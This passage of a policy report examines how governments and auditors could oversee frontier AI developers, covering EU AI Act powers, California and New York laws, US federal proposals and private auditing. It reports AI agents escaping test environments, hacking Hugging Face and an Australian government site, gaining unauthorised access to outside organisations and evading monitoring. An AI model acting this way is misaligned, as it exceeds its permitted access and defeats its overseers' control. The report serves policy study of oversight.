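The June order had called for a clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate the fixes, and in July the White House launched it as Gold Eagle. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the lists of partners that get their cyber models early. A White House official again replied that participation was voluntary and that the government doesn't approve releases.

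The word "voluntary" seems to fit submitting a model for testing, which both companies did willingly before any of this happened. It fits the timing of a release and the choice of customers much less well, because a developer can decide these for itself only as long as officials don't object strongly, and it can't be sure in advance what they will object to. In response, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

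### Biology and loss of control

The order's threshold depends only on how good a model is at hacking. A specialised biology model could help someone design a dangerous virus and still fall below it. This gap matters because, according to the Congressional Research Service, no federal law gives the government broad authority to regulate AI in the biological sciences.

Defenders of the order can reply that the AI models that are best at hacking tend to be the most capable in other fields too, so a cyber threshold will usually catch the general-purpose models that matter for biology. The order doesn't confine the government to cyber tests once it has such a model, though its agreement with the developer might. The August framework's reference to "national security risks" may also cover more than cyber risks. This is a good reply for the largest general models, but not for specialised ones.

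Loss of control is a harder problem for the security view. Hacking tests show part of what a system would need to escape its developer's control, but not whether it would try or whether the developer would notice. The timing is also wrong, because the summer's accidents happened during testing and development. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell told a hearing about one in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If companies follow the official advice and submit models just before release, the government will see them only after the stage when these accidents happened.

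### Open models and unequal access

An American company that publishes its weights also avoids the review, so the framework requires least of developers whose releases nobody can reverse. It does not cover Chinese developers, who lead in open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that this could give Chinese companies a boost.

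Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same article, replied that a scheme built on cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models. The government has other tools, such as trade restrictions or official warnings against using the models. It can also test an open model without the developer's consent once the weights are public. In July CAISI and AISI did this with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, as Representative Ro Khanna (2026) noted in a letter. But by then anyone could download the model, so first access was no longer possible. Officials told companies they were considering including open-weight models in the policy, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

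Secrecy makes it difficult to tell whether the government treats companies equally. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of firms attended the briefing on the framework, and that smaller ones fear the framework will entrench the large closed developers. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). CAISI's public reports could have offered some reassurance, but officials had reportedly told it to stop issuing them, as Senator Budd's office (2026) noted in June. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who qualifies as a trusted partner.

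The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, so it may sometimes prefer exploiting a flaw to having it fixed. The order partly deals with this by putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and giving the NSA an advisory role. Foreign developers may still hesitate to hand their models to an American spy agency, and Ropes & Gray thinks this could divide American and foreign AI companies.

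### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISSI

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

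Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on military cyber security, wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser on 13 October. They said companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. They wanted NIST and its institute, by then renamed CAISSI, to write safety and security standards faster, with enough money and expertise to keep up. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to their work. Intelligence agencies are not central to their plan (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

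This would keep much of the appeal of the security view. The national laboratories design nuclear weapons, have secure facilities and cleared staff, and have more expertise in biology than the NSA. CAISI already brings such people together in a taskforce called TRAINS, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The NSA is a member, but CAISI, a civilian institute, leads the taskforce.

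The Force held its first official meeting two days after the senators wrote. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", so it is at least looking at the two areas that the June order left out. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and a vice chair of the Force, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

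CAISSI therefore does most of the technical work but makes few of the decisions. It has the testing agreements with developers, and its staff ran the tests on GPT-5.6 and on Fable's safeguards. But the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and companies will send their incident reports through a system run by a defence official. The Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so all of these bodies still depend largely on what companies agree to tell them.

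## The case for legal powers to demand information

After the disputes of June 2026, the American government had better access to Anthropic's models, but no law set out what officials could ask for next time or when the company could refuse. People who want a statute think a body responsible for public safety shouldn't have to work without such rules. They would give it a defined duty, secure funding, and the right to demand documents, models and incident reports. The European Union already has a similar law, and California and New York have narrower ones.

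### Why a statute?

Voluntary access is least reliable with the developers a government most needs to check. A developer with good safeguards loses little by letting outsiders test them by attacking them, but one that has neglected safety has a reason to refuse, or to offer a test so late that nobody can act on the results. Officials can't easily tell which kind of developer they are dealing with. If they have a legal right to the records, a developer that refuses to hand them over is breaking the law.

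AI companies have responded differently to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. But the Act itself binds all of them, so Meta still has to answer the Commission's questions.

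The argument applies especially to the automation of AI research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the evidence comes from internal deployments, which companies have reasons to keep private. It also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so reporting will be harder to set up if governments wait. Voluntary reports would also be hard to compare. If one company counts the hours its researchers save and another counts the computing power its AI agents use, nobody can work out how fast the industry as a whole is moving.

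A statute can also restrain the government. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. A request for information under the EU's AI Act must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. These requirements protect developers, which is probably one reason Anthropic asked for a statutory process after its models went offline.

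If Parliament gave AISI a duty to study loss of control, a minister who wanted to end that work would have to change the law, and the public could complain if AISI neglected it. Secure funding is harder to write into law. In the US, a statute can authorise a budget for several years, but Congress still has to appropriate the money.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, as planned, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so the Commission can question American developers too.

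The Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that they must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The Commission's AI Office can therefore learn of a model before its release.

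An investigation will usually begin with documents. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act makes it keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but doesn't have to. A panel of 60 independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

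If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* requires the Office to consult a board of member states first, and lets the European Commission appoint outside experts to do the testing. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, also lets officials ask for the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can require the company to switch off logging that would show it how they are testing the model.

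On paper, the EU AI Office can demand far more from companies than AISI or CAISI can. But it doesn't have to test each new model before release, and companies don't have to wait for it to do so. It may have less access to a typical new model than AISI does, but more access to a model it has decided to investigate.

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's main rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model, or giving incomplete or misleading answers. It must show intent or negligence and give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

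All this could take months, so the Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases. If it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. In September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

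### The Code of Practice and the first requests

Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office certain information without waiting for a request. Under the version published in July 2025, they submit their safety framework, which explains how they assess and manage severe risks. By the time they release a model, they also submit a report on its risks and safeguards. They report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

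The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests dealt with cyber security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

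The EU AI Office also required OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about the summer's incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but that it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is good evidence for legal powers, because without them the Office could only have asked again.

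It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened. The agents were still in testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the rules extend to models that escape a test environment. A company could argue that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, which would exclude an unreleased one. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. That wording favours the Commission, but a company facing a large fine would have good reason to go to court.

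Legal powers also don't guarantee that officials hear about an incident first. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts may be right if OpenAI sent the notice after the post, or if the AI Office received it and didn't tell Parliament.

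### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on reports from companies and gives officials little power to ask for more. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has further rules for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, rather than to a safety institute. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

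Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff who need to know may see them. The office can pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, so CAISI has no right to see them.

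California's law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control and the theft of model weights count only if they cause death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody seems to have been hurt, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California may therefore not learn about near misses that would help it prevent worse incidents.

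SB 53 does more to make companies keep their promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a large developer, and one with $500 million in revenue could face a fine about 15 times as large in the EU. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

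The law gives the office no power to inspect a model or demand further documents. If a report looks incomplete, the office can ask the company for more information or refer the matter to the attorney general, who could seek evidence through a lawsuit.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet known how well it works.

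### Cost, slower science, leaks and the legal minimum

A regulator costs money because it needs lawyers and investigators as well as scientists. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and that the Commission wants 38 more. Supporters of a statute reply that very few companies need watching. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, wants the office to concentrate on the developers of the most capable models. ARI's proposal covers only companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A $100 million regulator would cost no more to run than one of these companies spends on training. I therefore think cost is a weak objection in principle, though the money can still be hard to get from a legislature.

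The worry about slower science is more serious. If AISI's results might support a fine, its staff would have to document the work well enough to survive a court case, and they might prefer an established test to a better new one. A regulator can reduce the problem by separating testing from enforcement, as the AI Office does with its safety and compliance teams. ARI also separates the people who test models from those who inspect a company's practices. Neither arrangement removes the problem, because the inspectors will sometimes need the testers' results.

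Leaks could do great harm. A government that demands model weights may create a second copy for spies to steal, and the company can't refuse on the grounds that it distrusts the government's security. The best solution is to test the model on the company's own systems, which the EU rules allow. The rules also require the Commission to check the security of outside experts before appointing them. But the power to switch off logging, which stops a company from learning the test and preparing for it, also makes it harder to find out later whether somebody on the government's side copied something.

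The hardest objection to answer is that, under legal powers, developers will share only what the law requires. Companies now tell AISI things that lawmakers would not have thought to require. Once lawyers have to approve every document, staff may stop calling to mention that a model is behaving oddly. SB 53 gives companies plenty of room to share only the minimum, because it requires summaries and lets companies set their own schedule.

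Supporters can reply that the legal minimum doesn't have to be low. The Commission can ask for any information it needs to check compliance, and can fine a company whose answer is incomplete. The law can also make it safer for companies to be honest. ARI's plan would not penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect one that corrected its own mistakes in good faith. Employees can also report problems. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers, and the AI Office has a secure channel for reports from people who work with AI companies.

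A company can also cooperate voluntarily with one body while another regulates it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and both have continued to give AISI models to test. But AISI can't fine them, so their cooperation doesn't show that it could become the regulator and keep the same relationship.

### Proposals for a federal law

The most modest American proposal is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make the US centre permanent in law. It would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because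 nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee vote is the last known step as of early December, and the bill must still pass the full House and the Senate.

The bill would provide a legal basis and perhaps more money, but Roll Call describes no new power over companies. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would add rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill includes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a company that refused to comply for a month could owe about $7.5 million for a single violation.

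OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's June order, proposes requiring developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI for testing before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend changes but couldn't block a launch. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded, which would put it under more pressure than a private letter from a tester. OpenAI also proposes that developers share measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

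The blueprint has two weak points. If CAISI missed the deadline for a test, even because it lacked staff, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore defeat the requirement by underfunding CAISI. The blueprint would also limit mandatory reporting to incidents involving deployed models, which would leave out the summer's accidents in testing, including OpenAI's own.

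ARI proposes much stronger powers. Government examiners would test each company's models and inspect its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams do at the largest banks. They would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. Private auditors could later take over some of the work of checking that companies follow their frameworks, but the government would always judge the frameworks themselves. The rules would cover internal deployment as well as public release.

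Companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their AI research, modelled on the financial reports that listed companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would disclose figures that officials could follow over time, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of results that a human had checked. If something important changed between reports, they would have four business days to tell the government. A company could still make the figures look better, for instance by counting thousands of results as checked when staff had only glanced at them, so ARI would also ask whether reviewers had the time and information to judge the work properly.

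Under ARI's proposed rules, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days without officials having to show a court such evidence. Under ARI's rules, they would have had to go to court within three days or let the model back online.

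The two blueprints also differ on state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal system exists. Until then, it wants states to copy one another's rules and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by following an equally strict federal one, but states could still set stricter rules. OpenAI's version is simpler for a large developer, but ARI's is safer if Congress passes a weak law, because California and New York could keep their own laws.

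### AISI still has no statute

Britain came close to promising its AI safety institute such powers. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said he would make developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, separate from his department. He renamed the institute three months later, but no law followed. AISI remains a directorate of the ministry, and the Cabinet committee and international guardrails that Burnham announced after AISI's November letter would not change that.

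Parliament could legislate in stages. A short act could give AISI a duty, a budget and some independence without any power over companies, much as the Obernolte bill would do for the American centre. Future ministers would then find it harder to shrink AISI or narrow its work, and developers would have no new reason to be guarded. Parliament could grant the right to demand information later, perhaps to a different body.

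The EU's rules apply to American developers because they want to sell in Europe, which partly answers the worry that Britain can't regulate foreign companies. Britain could use the same approach, but its market is much smaller, so a developer would lose less by launching there late.

| Law or proposal | Who could demand or receive information | What | From whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
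| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | Documents, answers to questions, access to models and weights | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for imminent dangers | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; summaries of risks from internal use | Frontier developers; only large ones for the summaries | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
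| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Obernolte bill, approved in committee | US centre | No new power reported | Companies that agree | None reported |
| ARI blueprint | Federal regulator | Examinations, incident reports, quarterly filings on automated AI research | Developers above thresholds for computing power and training costs | For Congress to set |
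| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI, for model tests and research measurements | Tests before release, incident reports, measurements of AI-driven research | Developers of the most capable models | For Congress to set |
| Britain at present | AISI | Nothing by right | Companies that agree | None |

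## The case for private auditors working to public standards

A government that can demand a developer's records still needs people who understand them, and it may struggle to hire enough. Some people therefore want governments to write the safety standards, accredit auditors (confirm that they are competent and independent) and leave most of the testing to private firms and non-profits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how private auditing could work. An auditor would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare the developer's practices with relevant standards. Some of the co-authors work at organisations that already evaluate models and could gain business from such audits. One of these organisations, METR, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments.

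### Why use private auditors?

The state can't match what AI companies pay. An audit firm can pay more than AISI does and pass the cost on to developers. It can also hire whenever it wins a client, while a public body has to wait for the next budget. But experts are scarce, so some of the people a firm hires would otherwise have worked for AISI.

ARI wants government examiners to start the work, but it accepts part of this argument. It thinks the government can keep enough expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously as the number of companies and models grows.

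Several auditors can also check one another. If AISI's method for testing a safeguard had a flaw, there might be nobody else with the access to notice it. Two auditors who examined the same safeguard and disagreed would give officials a reason to look again. But if each developer picks only one auditor, there are no second findings to compare, and competition may reward the most lenient auditors.

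Private auditing is also familiar from other industries. Listed companies pay outside accountants to check their books, and private laboratories test electrical goods before they go on sale. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to attack their computer systems. AI developers could protect their secrets with the kind of confidentiality agreements used in those cases.

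Auditors may be especially useful for preventing accidents like those of summer 2026, some of which began in misconfigured test environments. An auditor could have checked beforehand whether the agents could reach the internet and whether anyone was monitoring them. Testing the finished model would not have revealed either. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal deployment, its security and how it makes decisions about safety.

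### How much an audit can establish

An audit can be anything from a brief test of one model to a long investigation of a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

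At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. But levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a very good audit today depends partly on the developer's honesty. This weakens the claim that auditors would free the public from having to trust AI companies.

Audits also go out of date quickly. A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days of the auditor's visit, so an annual check like the one in finance would miss many changes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply. Automated systems would monitor for changes, and auditors would do another review after a new release or serious incident.

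### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

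The Accord is voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

The companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists three steps due by 31 December: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is weaker, because the companies only "aim" to hold a committee meeting by the same date, according to the White House statement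 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The Accord provides for private auditors but not for the public standards that this view requires. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could set itself an easy one and pass. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but the industry would still be writing the rules. The companies will also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start with nothing definite to audit against. They have no deadline for finishing their work.

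Under the Accord, audit reports go to the board committee, but companies don't appear to be required to share them with CAISSI, any other agency or the public. If an auditor found that a model could evade its developer's monitoring, the government might not find out. The early-warning system the Force is building could pass on some findings, but only those that companies report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version.

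The Accord doesn't settle who can be an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define the necessary qualifications, what counts as independence or how conflicts of interest should be handled. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep its biggest risks outside the scope of the audit. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careless firms will undercut careful ones. Both writers are auditors with a commercial interest in strict rules, which would keep out cheaper competitors. But their worry is reasonable, because a developer has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if customers can't tell it from a superficial one.

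The six companies also gave themselves only four weeks to find auditors. ARI wrote in August that no healthy market of independent verifiers existed, so some companies will probably hire general cybersecurity assessors or small non-profits that have never audited a whole AI company.

Other proposals would give outsiders a larger role. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would make developers embed outside evaluators in their development work. These evaluators could notice a problem during training, months before an auditor of the finished model would. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry funds and a federal agency oversees.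 This would suit companies that want common tests, but the standards would be meaningfully public only if the government could reject weak ones.

### Britain's plan for an assurance industry

The British government sees private auditing partly as a source of economic growth. Its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, set out to professionalise the market and came with an £11 million fund for new technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the wider sector accounts for 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government calculated it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year with the right support. That forecast is little help in judging how well the audits would work.

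In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed building this industry around AISI. New firms could build on Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and hire people who already know how to use it. AISI would also help the government set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, where officials may want the auditor to be British. The UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met these requirements. Government buyers would have a list of suppliers, and the firms could use their certificates to win private customers.

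The proposal would give AISI useful work that doesn't depend on seeing models before release. But ministers would have to widen its mandate, which now centres on security research, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff.

It would also do more to help British buyers of AI than to help anyone check a frontier developer. A certified firm could test the system that a power company plans to install, but would have no more right than AISI to see OpenAI's internal records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could improve access by requiring frontier audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. A developer that wanted those contracts would have to give an auditor access.

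### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The main weakness of private auditing is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client.

Private auditing has failed badly in finance. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. It approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

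Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The downgrades resulted partly from this conflict and partly from the agencies' models, which badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. Honest auditors of AI could make similar mistakes.

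In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published clearer evidence from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

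The results suggest that changing who hires and pays auditors can make them more honest. But a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Officials could repeat some of an auditor's model tests, and software such as Inspect keeps the logs they would need. An interview about the company's safety culture would be harder to recheck.

ARI has proposed similar remedies for AI. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. In a mature market, a developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Auditors would rotate between companies, and the share of revenue they could earn from any one developer would be capped.

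The cap would be difficult to set while there are so few developers. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its revenue from each one. A cap of 10% would force it to find other clients, and a higher cap might leave it afraid of losing one. This is one reason to have the government assign auditors as well as limit the share of revenue they get from any one client.

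If officials assign auditors, they could send a hostile one to a company they dislike. Developers might well worry about this after the Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic in June. Choosing at random from a list of accredited auditors would remove most of this risk.

Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They propose standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around for favourable terms. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

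None of this would make a developer act on an independent auditor's findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants companies to have a duty to fix deficiencies, and channels for reporting failed checks to the relevant people outside the company. Without these, developers could ignore private auditors' findings, as they can AISI's.

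### What supporters leave to the state

Even supporters of private auditing want governments to keep some of the work. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists capabilities that no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments could give some auditors security clearances, but would still have to decide what to show them. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may reveal how to build one, so officials have good reason to limit that work to very few people.

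ARI also proposes that the government inspect the auditors' work, settle disagreements between them and develop standards for new or disputed dangers. Only the government could impose penalties. Government examiners would always do some of the testing themselves, partly so they could tell when an auditor's results looked wrong.

Microsoft, which isn't among the Accord's six signatories, goes further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026). It wants qualified third parties to assess AI systems, but also wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that these models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that government expertise and sensitive data are most valuable for testing them. Private auditors could still take over much of the routine work, but the state would need to keep scientists able to test the models that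 are hardest to assess, and would have to compete with developers and auditors to hire them.

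## Do states that host frontier developers have special duties?

States that host frontier developers may have duties to the rest of the world that other states don't. Governments may have to keep testing the hardest-to-test models themselves, but only a few have a frontier developer that is subject to their own courts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, Moonshot and Alibaba are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

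### The argument in four steps

The argument for special duties begins with the host state's control over developers. A host state can pass a law that lets officials inspect a developer, order it to change a model or stop it from training one, and can enforce that law with its own courts and police. Other governments have less direct control. The European Commission, for example, can fine an American company or keep its model off the European market, but it can't shut down a data centre in Texas. The host can also influence what other governments see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in autumn 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

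After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed how Australia, which hosts no large developer, should deal with such incidents. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them.

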